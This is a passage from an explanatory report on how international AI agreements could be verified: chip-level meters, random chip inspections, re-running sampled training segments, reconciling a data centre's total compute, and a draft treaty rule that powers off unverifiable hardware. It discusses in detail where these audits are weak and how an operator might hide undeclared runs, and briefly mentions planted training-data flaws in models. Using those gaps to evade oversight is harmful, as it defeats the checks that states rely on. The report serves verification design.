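O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without meters grows with every year of delay, and they favour methods that can be added to chips already in use. One such method is to replace the network cards, which Petrie and Aarne think could take two to four years if the new cards are easy to integrate. They estimate that encrypting traffic on the cards would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power. But in Nvidia's newer racks, 72 chips exchange data over a separate internal network that bypasses these cards, so a verifier would probably have to treat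 the whole rack as one source and protect it as a unit.

A country that buys foreign chips may fear that the manufacturer has hidden a way to spy on it or falsify the count. The designers would publish the guarantee processor's design so that other countries could compare it with randomly chosen chips. Checking this processor is much easier than inspecting an entire AI chip, whose design is a trade secret. The designers also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result when two agree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design could still introduce subtle weaknesses that are very hard to rule out. A verifier who trusts no chip has to account for the data centre's compute by other means.

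The fear of remote control has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. It was never widely adopted because of concerns about privacy and security flaws. The fear is reasonable here too, because some versions of the guarantee processor would stop a chip that broke a rule or lacked a current licence. Ansari notes that many states would not accept one party having this power, and that nobody has worked out in detail how to share it.

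But a meter doesn't need an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues would make it impossible to trigger the enclosure's tamper response remotely, and they conclude that early versions should probably only verify claims, with no forced updates. Updates could require signatures from several parties, and an operator could decline one and keep using the chip, since its receipts would show which version it was running. This answers much of the objection, but the parties that sign updates could still agree to add controls later. Petrie and colleagues say early devices probably couldn't restrict what a properly authorised update might do.

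## Inspecting chip logs and re-running parts of a training run

An audit can go beyond counting operations and check what the chips were training and whether that broke a rule. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the first full design for such an audit. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model held in their memory, and operators would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would use an international directory of chip owners to learn which chips exist, then sample some and check that each fingerprint matched a declared run.

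### Fingerprints and training records

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the parameters, often millions or billions of numbers that change at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, copies the slice to the operator's storage and computes a hash of it. The chip keeps the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier can't work out the parameters from the hash, but if the operator later produces the slice, the verifier can check that it gives the same hash.

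The operator's record of a run contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The operator has to submit hashes of the matching record for every snapshot its chips log, even for small runs, because a slice of parameters doesn't show how large the run was.

Inspectors confirm a sampled chip's serial number, read its logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this in the data centre, or the operator can send the chip to a neutral site. They must then check that the training record leads to the logged snapshot. Since the record contains trade secrets, this happens on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the record onto the cluster, which checks that it matches the hashes and re-executes parts of the run. The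 verifier learns only whether the record passed.

A verified record would remove most of the error in an estimate from billing records. It gives the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), so calculating the model FLOP as 6 × P × D doesn't require assuming a utilisation. It also shows the number format and whether the developer recomputed intermediate results.

The design depends on firmware that chipmakers would have to write and sign. The firmware would need to find the parameters in memory, and their location varies between programs.

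### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and that each of them reveals it when inspected. A randomly chosen chip did not take part with probability 1 − f. If inspectors choose n chips from a large stock, the chance that none of them took part is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching the run is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 chips. For small fractions, n is roughly 3/f, so the verifier needs about 600 inspections if 0.5% of the chips took part and 3,000 if 0.1% did. For a given f, the size of the stock doesn't matter. Inspecting 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of detection whether 1,000 chips out of 100,000 were tampered with or 100 out of 10,000.

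A participating chip reveals the run only if it logged a snapshot while the run was under way. If chips log m snapshots a day on average, at random times, the chance of at least one snapshot in t days is 1 − e^(−mt). The fraction of chips that would reveal the run is then

f × (1 − e^(−mt)),

which takes the place of f in the first formula. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days. Over 30 days, 95% of the participating chips would log at least one, and the number of inspections rises only from 299 to 314. With one snapshot every 100 days, just 26% of the chips would have one, and the verifier would need 1,155 inspections.

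Logging more often than every ten days would therefore gain little, and it could slow training significantly because the chips in a large run have to wait for each other. With 10,000 chips, one snapshot per chip every ten days already means 1,000 interruptions a day. If each interruption held up the whole run for a second, the operator would lose a little over 1% of its training time.

When the rule limits training compute, a snapshot from before the run reached the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs at least twice as large as the limit. Smaller overruns are harder to catch. If a run spends only its last three days above the limit, 26% of its chips will have logged a snapshot in that time, and the verifier again needs 1,155 inspections.

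The length of a run has little effect on the chance of catching it. A run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips but goes through twice as many rounds of inspection. With 300 inspections a month, the verifier has a 95.10% chance of catching a run that uses 1% of the chips for one month and a 95.06% chance of catching one that uses 0.5% for two months. Shavit found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5% even when a run took 100 times as long. Spreading a run over more chips for a shorter time doesn't lower the chance, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold them.

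Shavit's own figures assume a 90% chance of detection and H100s running at their full 16-bit rate. The table shows how many inspections are needed per year.

| Training run | Operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

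The figure of 771 inspections follows from the formulas. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations would keep about 314 H100s busy for a year, or 0.314% of 100,000 chips. About 95% of those 314 would have a snapshot from the past month, which leaves 0.298%, and ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.00298) is 771. This calculation cautiously assumes full utilisation. At 40%, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so about 308 inspections would be enough.

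The last column matters for a treaty because several firms or states could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Finding runs the size of GPT-3 would take about thirty times as many, so the method suits only rules about very large runs.

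### Repeating a segment

All of this works only if the verifier can tell a true record from a false one. Re-running all of the training would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which gave developers a way to prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and compares the result with the later one.

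The two results usually differ slightly, even when the operator is honest, because chips round after every addition. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits and had to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. A real chip keeps more digits, but it splits each sum among thousands of circuits, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip and on how many chips share the work. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow. *Proof-of-Learning* found that results stayed much closer to the original when the verifier restarted from a checkpoint after each pass through the data than when it repeated the whole run.

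The verifier therefore has to set a tolerance. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) divide the distance between the repeated result and the claimed one by the distance that the parameters moved during the repeated segment. An honest segment scores close to 0, and one that the operator never computed scores 1. They trained a model of their own, repeated segments of the training, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw.

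For image classifiers, whose calculations varied most from run to run, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The test still wrongly rejected about 3% of the honest image-classifier runs. With a tolerance at the high end of the range, it accepted one segment even though the operator had computed only 70% of it. A wide tolerance therefore leaves the operator some room to misstate the work, as a wide error margin on a meter would.

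The number of segments to repeat is calculated the same way as the number of chips to inspect. If a fraction s of the segments is false, the probability that k random segments include at least one false one is 1 − (1 − s)^k. The verifier has to repeat 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching a run in which 10% are false. Nguyen and colleagues repeated ten, for which the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs should pass. Between 31% and 49% passed, and the excess over 35% was mostly due to chance in which segments were drawn. The formula holds only if the operator can't learn which segments the verifier will draw before committing to the whole record.

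Random draws work best when false segments are common. If only one segment in 2,160 is false, 29 draws have a 1.3% chance of including it. Two other checks require no re-training. Shavit suggests that the operator disclose how far the parameters moved between checkpoints, which would help the verifier choose which segments to check. Nguyen and colleagues add that the hashes should show that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the finished model.

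Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether statistics reported by the operator could replace re-execution. When they compared a fabricated run with an honest one, their detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

It is still unknown whether a well-designed false record could survive re-execution. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which false records passed the original proof-of-learning check and took less compute to produce than honest training, but they did not test their own method against such records. Shavit's audit has to meet a higher standard, because an operator with something to hide knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute than the original run did. Shavit asks researchers to find a provably secure method and suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret until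 then.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, strengthened the check by having the developer commit to the random seed in advance. They also had the verifier test whether the model fits the recorded data unusually well just after training on it, since models do so temporarily. Their procedures caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they would catch others.

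### What re-execution costs

The compute a verifier needs depends on how many segments it repeats and how long they are. If the operator of the 90-day run on 32,768 H100s saved a checkpoint every hour, the run would have 2,160 segments, and repeating 29 of them would take 1.3% of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for about 40 days.

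With a checkpoint every ten minutes, re-running 29 segments would take 0.2% of the run's compute and occupy the cluster for about a week. But Shavit expects each checkpoint of a large model to take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, hourly checkpoints would fill about 11 petabytes over the run, and ten-minute checkpoints would fill about 65. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by having the operator commit to hashes of all the checkpoints after each pass through the data, then keep only the segments drawn for checking. They suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that early draws don't reveal later ones.

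In the paper's experiments, the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to retrain the model, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model. That would be infeasible for a leading model. The re-execution itself took less than 1.5 seconds, compared with 6 to 25 seconds for retraining a mid-sized model. A verifier of large runs could perhaps set the tolerance by repeating a few segments on several machines, but nobody has shown how well this works. The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than an ordinary language model.

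Shavit expects the total cost of such audits to rise in proportion to the compute that operators use, and argues that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. A verifier with a power meter can also use re-execution to learn how much energy the declared work uses.

### Progress on exact reproduction

If a repeated segment matched the original to the last bit, the verifier could compare hashes and would not have to allow for small differences. In 2023 Shavit assumed an exact match was impractical. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved one on three types of Nvidia chip by having the trainer log its rounding decisions so that the auditor could copy them. The largest model it tested had 117 million parameters.

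Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went much further in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using software that fixes the order of every addition. Anyone can repeat any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single consumer device, including an Apple computer, and get exactly the same result. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. But training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, and chip utilisation was only about 5%.

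In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) considerably reduced this overhead for training with 4-bit numbers. Adding numbers with so few digits often requires no rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't matter. Their software checks that no rounding is needed and does a slower, exact calculation where it can't confirm this. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on Nvidia and AMD chips and got identical results. On AMD chips, the results also stayed the same when they divided the work differently. With larger inputs, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, and with smaller inputs up to 77.3% longer.

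Reproducing a run exactly adds less overhead if the verifier uses the same setup as the operator. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, which can reproduce a run exactly only if the configuration is the same. The verifier of a very large run would then need a very large trusted cluster. To repeat a step on fewer chips, the verifier also has to use the same data in the same batches, which many data-loading programs don't guarantee. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the batches identical whatever the number of chips.

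Another approach shifts the extra work to the auditor, so the operator doesn't have to change its training software. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and order their additions, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplications are most of the work in training, but an exact replay would also have to reproduce the other calculations and the exchanges between chips.

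Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the operator can't commit to that data beforehand. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating such training bit for bit and includes an example with a half-billion-parameter model.

Bit-for-bit agreement across different chips may not yet be worth the overhead if the aim is to check how much compute a run took. Repeating a sample of segments adds around 1% to a run, whereas making results match exactly across vendors' chips adds at least 12% to the whole run. Exact matching matters more for finding a hidden flaw that someone planted with a few training examples, because a check that allows small differences might miss it. Developers also have their own reasons to want exact matching. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, proposes bit-for-bit comparison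 as a way to find bugs in production training runs, where faulty hardware can silently corrupt the results. Because of such faults, an honest operator's record may sometimes fail an exact match.

### Chips that nobody declared

Even if every check works, an audit can miss some usage. A snapshot shows what a chip held at one moment, and the next comes an average of ten days later. Undeclared work that occupies few chips for a short time will probably not appear in the sample. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 314 inspections a month give a 95% chance of finding an undeclared run that uses 1,000 chips for the month. At 40% utilisation, that run would perform about 10^24 operations. This is 1% of what the whole data centre could do in that time at the same utilisation, so the audit can detect much smaller discrepancies than billing records can. Having the same chance of finding a run half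 that size would take about twice as many inspections.

The percentage refers only to chips that inspectors might sample. If an undeclared run uses only chips outside that group, f is zero and inspectors have no chance of detecting the run, however many chips they examine. Inspectors who sample from the operator's own inventory will never pick a chip that the operator left out. If they sample from an independent directory, they can ask for that chip by its serial number, and the operator has to produce it or explain its absence. About 300 such requests would give a 95% chance of exposing an operator that had concealed 1% of the chips the directory lists for it.

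Shavit thinks such a directory is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Monitors could count the chips at the factory and follow them to their owners, who would report resales and losses. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by then, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate them all. Even 10,000 A100s, at 40% utilisation, could perform 3.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, almost four times the European threshold. Shavit accepts that, because of unmonitored chips, the system could reliably detect only runs above a certain size.

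The audit would also miss some declared chips. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no dependable way for a chip to detect when it was training a model and should log a snapshot. The design therefore exempts any chips that the operator does not let the verifier monitor. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 might narrow this exemption, but their false-alarm rates in a busy data centre are still unknown. Governments would need other evidence to find chips missing from every list, and Shavit suggests looking for the data centres that house them.

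## Accounting for all the compute in a data centre

By inspecting chips and re-running samples of work, a verifier can learn whether the declared work took place as declared. To learn whether it was all the work that took place, the verifier can reconcile the data centre's accounts. It estimates how much computing the chips did in total, subtracts the work that the operator declared and the verifier checked, and examines what is left:

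remainder = total compute − declared and checked compute.

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, no such run can have taken place on those chips, so the verifier doesn't have to look for one. A verifier could in principle do the same with other resources, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, points out that electricity has many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up too little space to track. AI chips are bulky and specialised, so accounting for them intrudes less on other activities.

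### How small the error has to be

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s that runs for a year at 40% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, it performs

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

A hidden run of 10^26 operations would be 8% of this total, and a run of 10^25 would be 0.8%. To have a 95% chance of detecting a run with a 5% false alarm rate, the run must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the error in the remainder. That standard deviation must therefore be below about 2.4% of the total for the larger run and 0.24% for the smaller one. Both estimates in the subtraction contribute to the error, so if they are independent and equally good, each must be accurate to about 1.7% to reveal the larger run. An estimate from billing records, with its uncertainty of 26%, is far too imprecise. At this site, the verifier would have a 95%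 chance of detecting hidden work only if it reached about ten runs of 10^26.

The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger site.

| H100s at the site | Total in a year (FLOP) | A 10^26 run as a share of the total | Largest error that still reveals it | Smallest run that a 1% error reveals (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 80% | 24% | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 8% | 2.4% | 4.1 × 10^25 |
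| 1,000,000 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 0.8% | 0.24% | 4.1 × 10^26 |

With an error of 1%, accounting for all the compute at the smallest site would detect runs well below the European threshold, but at the largest site it could miss a run several times California's threshold. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium at large plants.

The chips at one site tend to run similar work on identical hardware, so a wrong assumption about their utilisation shifts every estimate in the same direction. The percentage error from that assumption does not shrink as the site grows, as it would if errors were independent from chip to chip and partly cancelled. Dividing the site into ten halls and reconciling each one separately helps only if the hidden run is concentrated in a few of them, because a run spread evenly is the same small share of each hall as of the whole site.

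### Three ways to draw up the balance

An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to compare the total with the declared work. In all three, the verifier first checks the declared work, partly by re-running some of it. Two of the methods then compare the total with the model FLOP this work took. Instruments in the data centre don't measure model FLOP, so the verifier has to convert one figure into the units of the other.

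The simplest unit is the chip-hour. Meters on the power supply of each server can show when its chips were active, and seals and cameras can protect the meters. The verifier then calculates how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation here is the rate of model FLOP as a share of the hardware's peak rate. Repeated operations lower utilisation, so they need no separate correction. The verifier assumes that the operator worked about as efficiently as anyone can, because an operator that exceeded the assumed utilisation would finish in fewer hours than the verifier calculated and could use the remaining hours for other work.

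This assumption can be unfair to honest operators. The example site has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose its operator achieves 40% utilisation and declares all 1.25 × 10^27 operations as model FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 701 million hours. The other 175 million would be enough for 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 50%, so the operator appears to have room for three large hidden runs. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator really achieves 50%, the same 175 million hours are free for undeclared work, but the accounts balance. To reveal a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the verifier would have to know the site's utilisation to within about one percentage point. For a run of 10^25, it would have to know it to within a tenth of a point.

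Nobody has shown that a verifier can account for all the compute in a data centre. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The appendix suggests using the best utilisation known from similar clusters instead of a theoretical maximum, and helping operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. That would reduce false alarms, but a state may not want to teach a rival to train models more efficiently.

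A verifier can instead compare operations with operations. It estimates the hardware FLOP from the energy the chips used, and calculates

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP.

The verifier doesn't need to assume a utilisation rate, but must decide how much repeated computation to allow. The most cautious ratio of operations performed to operations required is 1, which allows no repetition. This is normally correct for inference. In training with full recomputation, however, the true ratio is 4/3, so a quarter of an honest operator's hardware FLOP would appear unaccounted for. If the verifier allowed 4/3 for everybody, an operator whose declared work involved no repetition could leave up to a quarter of the site's operations undeclared. A rule could forbid recomputation, but this would make training substantially less efficient.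 It seems better to set the ratio for each run, because a verified training record shows whether the developer recomputed intermediate results.

The energy side of this method is much weaker. A run of 10^26 would take 3.2% of the example site's peak capacity over the year. Even after a series of further checks, a power meter could still miss 5.9% of peak capacity on an A100, or 3.0% if the verifier could also measure the overhead directly. On those figures, the method might just reveal a run of 10^26 under favourable assumptions, but could not reveal one of 10^25.

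The remaining method doesn't count operations, so it makes no assumption about utilisation or repetition. The verifier counts active chip-hours and accepts those whose physical signature, such as the pattern of power draw, matches declared and checked work. In an early test of this idea, Kimpson's monitor compared an H200's supply current with recordings of permitted work. It detected all 188 episodes of training in a day of recordings, each between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. If its false-alarm rate of 0.6% on decode held across the example site, 5.3 million chip-hours of permitted work would be left unexplained, enough for 7.5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. That would be accurate enough to rule out a training run of 10^26 operations, but only just accurate enough to rule out one of 10^25.

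The calculation extrapolates a long way from a result for one chip and one small model. A matching signature also shows only how long a chip did a certain kind of work, so the method would fail if a chip could produce the same signature while doing much less work than the verifier expected. The appendix lists this as an open research problem. For now, the signature method looks the most promising of the three, mainly because the verifier doesn't have to guess the utilisation or work out operations from energy. Signatures could also support the chip-hour method, since a change that raised utilisation above the assumed value might alter the power pattern as well.

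### Examining the remainder

Some of the remainder will have harmless causes, such as idle chips, crashed jobs and work unrelated to AI. Suppose declared and checked work explains 95% of the example site's chip-hours, and the operator can prove that chips were idle for another 3%. The remaining 2% is 17.5 million chip-hours, which is still too much to rule out a run of 10^26 operations. Such a run could take as few as 14 million H100-hours at full utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The unexplained share would have to fall below about 1.6% to rule one out.

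For work unrelated to AI, the operator could use ordinary processors instead, so the work would not need to be accounted for. It could also agree with the verifier on a way to check each kind of job, or open the code to inspection if the work isn't sensitive. If the chips had guarantee processors, the operator could combine a month of their signed receipts into one statement. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an operator of scientific simulations proving that a set of chips did no AI work that month. Guarantee processors would also let a developer prove that it had trained no model above a threshold, by showing that its compliant workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The verifier would learn the result without seeing the workloads.

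Much of the remaining compute may go to thousands of small experiments. Checking each one would take more effort than it was worth, but the verifier can't ignore them, because together they may use more compute than a prohibited run. The natural solution is to check a random sample, which requires a complete list of jobs that the operator can't alter afterwards.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

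*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes creating such a list from network traffic. The design places a device called a Secure Gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that passes through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data it was computed from.

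The gateway has to satisfy two parties who may not trust any chip the other has made. Passive optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that divide a beam of light, give each party a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can then recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier. The gateway also standardises the addressing and timing of the traffic, so that neither can carry information the hashes leave out. When it needs a random number, each party commits to one before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither party controls the result.

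Cankaya and colleagues give an example of how to trace a hash to the work it covers. Each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer. Two requests produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator looks up both requests and submits them with their answers. A trusted cluster then reruns the model on them and checks that the resulting packets give the same hash. If one hash covered a whole month, a single challenge would require repeating the month's work. Hashing fewer packets at a time reduces the work to repeat but produces more hashes to store.

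The number of challenges needed follows the same formula as the number of random chip inspections. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, however much traffic the site handles. The verifier can also make the challenges long after the event, using better software than it had at the time.

Storing a data centre's outgoing traffic appears affordable. If 100,000 chips of the H100's generation each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the outgoing traffic would be about 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store a year of traffic would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The traffic estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that each token travels separately with 200 bytes of packaging.

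It is much less certain that the device could keep up with a data centre's traffic. The only test so far, a software simulation, handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built devices that clean up traffic at such speeds, and reconfigurable chips can in theory compute hashes fast enough. Nobody has yet built a demonstration device, which Cankaya and colleagues expect would take a small team of engineers a few months.

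Even a perfect record of traffic can miss computation, because work whose results never leave the data centre produces almost no outgoing traffic. A 1% share of the records may also represent much more or less than 1% of the compute. A verifier can rule out hidden work indirectly, by showing that the work behind the traffic would have kept the chips busy all year and left no capacity for anything else. This requires reconciling the records with an estimate of total compute. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the estimate to other methods.

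The design also suits inference better than training. A chatbot's requests and answers enter and leave the data centre, but the exchanges between chips in a training run stay inside it. To cover training in the same detail, a verifier would need devices on the internal network, where traffic is so heavy that they could probably record only samples.

Some uncertainty remains about the traffic itself, because innocent rounding differences may make a re-run answer differ slightly from the original. For 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, information the re-runs can't account for could leave at up to 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the answers exactly would bring this rate close to zero, so exact reproduction may matter more here than in the audit of a training run,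 where the verifier can tolerate small differences.

### Auditing without revealing secrets

A hash can reveal the data it is meant to hide if it covers too little of it. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Unpredictable details packaged with the token, such as a time stamp, would make this harder, but Cankaya and colleagues prefer not to rely on them. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over a hundred packets, either of which makes guessing impractical.

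The greater risk comes when the operator has to produce the original data, which may include model parameters, code and customers' conversations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes an auditing room inside the operator's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The room contains at least three small computer systems from different supply chains, including one the operator trusts, one the verifier trusts and one supplied by a third party. Each receives the same data and performs the same checks, and no result leaves the room unless all the systems agree. If the work was compliant, the verifier might learn only that the challenged hashes passed.

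Re-running a large model takes fast chips, which both parties may distrust. The draft therefore separates the fast chip from a small, simple device that its owner can secure. The small device sends the fast chip the inputs to a calculation but withholds the operator's claimed result, so that a compromised chip can't fake a match. The small device then compares the two results itself. A precedent is the equipment that analyses radiation from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

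An auditing room at every site lets confidential data stay there, but each room adds another place where data could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but sites would have to send their confidential data to them. The draft leaves this choice open. For a treaty between rivals, on-site rooms seem more acceptable, since a state that won't let its data leave the country would refuse an audit that required it.

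Keeping records for an audit can also conflict with customers' privacy. Some AI companies offer not to keep their customers' data at all, and data protection law may limit how long a company can store it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping such data for perhaps only a few days if no discrepancy appears, letting large customers hold their own records, and exempting small ones. Each of these measures weakens the audit. For example, auditors can't use better software to check a record a year later if it was deleted after a few days, and they have to take exempt customers' work largely on trust.

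### Why rivals may want more than a total

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states would need more evidence even if a verifier could confirm a data centre's total compute and the share used for training. Its examples of rules include a requirement that models pass safety tests before deployment and a ban on uses such as covert influence campaigns. Two data centres could have identical totals even if one followed both rules and the other broke both. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies every piece of AI work, so that a verifier can select samples and check them against whatever rules apply.

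The objection is convincing for rules about which models a state runs and what it uses them for, but less so for a simple limit on compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a cap on how many chips a state owns requires no information about how they are used, only assurance that the state has no others. A limit on the size of training runs falls in between, because the verifier must know how the total compute divides into runs but not what the resulting models can do. Recording every piece of work is expensive and intrusive, so negotiators should decide what they want to forbid before choosing how much to record.

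A more general worry is that any single method may fail in a way that nobody has foreseen. The RAND-led paper's answer is to build six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices that record network traffic | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
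| Sensors such as power meters | Needs trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Hard for third parties to check |

With a full version of each layer, a verifier could answer four questions: whether the declared work took place as declared, whether it complied with the rules, whether known data centres did anything else, and whether there are any unknown data centres. Reconciliation addresses only the third question, and it depends on re-execution to check the declarations. A verifier who can answer three of the questions well but not the remaining one has not achieved much, because an operator needs only one gap.

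Using several layers makes a violation harder to hide, because the operator has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so 94% of the time. But the layers are not fully independent, because the traffic records and the sensors both rely on re-running work on a trusted cluster, and a flaw in that cluster would weaken both. Adding layers also increases false alarms. Three independent layers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag an honest operator 14% of the time.

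The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, and they fail for different reasons from the technical ones. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a hidden run. The RAND-led paper suggests that the operator regularly send many of its staff to a building that the verifier controls, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informer. This might work well in a company, but where a state can threaten an employee's family, it is hard to know how strongly a lack of reports suggests that there was no hidden run.

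### Switching off what nobody can verify

A treaty also needs a rule for cases where the accounts don't balance and further checks don't settle the matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that, under Article VII of the draft, hardware whose use cannot be verified must be powered off, and the verifier must continuously confirm that it stays off. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and require clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities.

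The example site shows why the draft needs such a rule. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours, which is 0.08% of their annual total. Detecting a run of that size by reconciliation would require an error below 0.024%, a hundredth of the error allowed for a run of 10^26. None of the methods described so far is nearly that accurate. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

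Requiring chips to be powered off makes verification much easier, because a verifier who can't tell training from inference can still tell whether a chip is drawing power. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has a strong reason to choose software and hardware that a verifier can check. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for monitored sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

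But the rule penalises honest operators for the verifier's poor instruments. If the example site had to shut down for a month, it would lose about 10^26 operations of legitimate work, and a verifier from a rival state might welcome that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a milder measure, a temporary pause during an investigation, and only in extreme cases. The stricter rule makes sense if one thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that a single undetected violation could be catastrophic. It would be disproportionate for a threshold that only triggers safety tests. Even the rule's supporters have reason to improve verification, since, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, states will be more willing to join an agreement that lets permitted work continue.

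### Data centres that nobody declared

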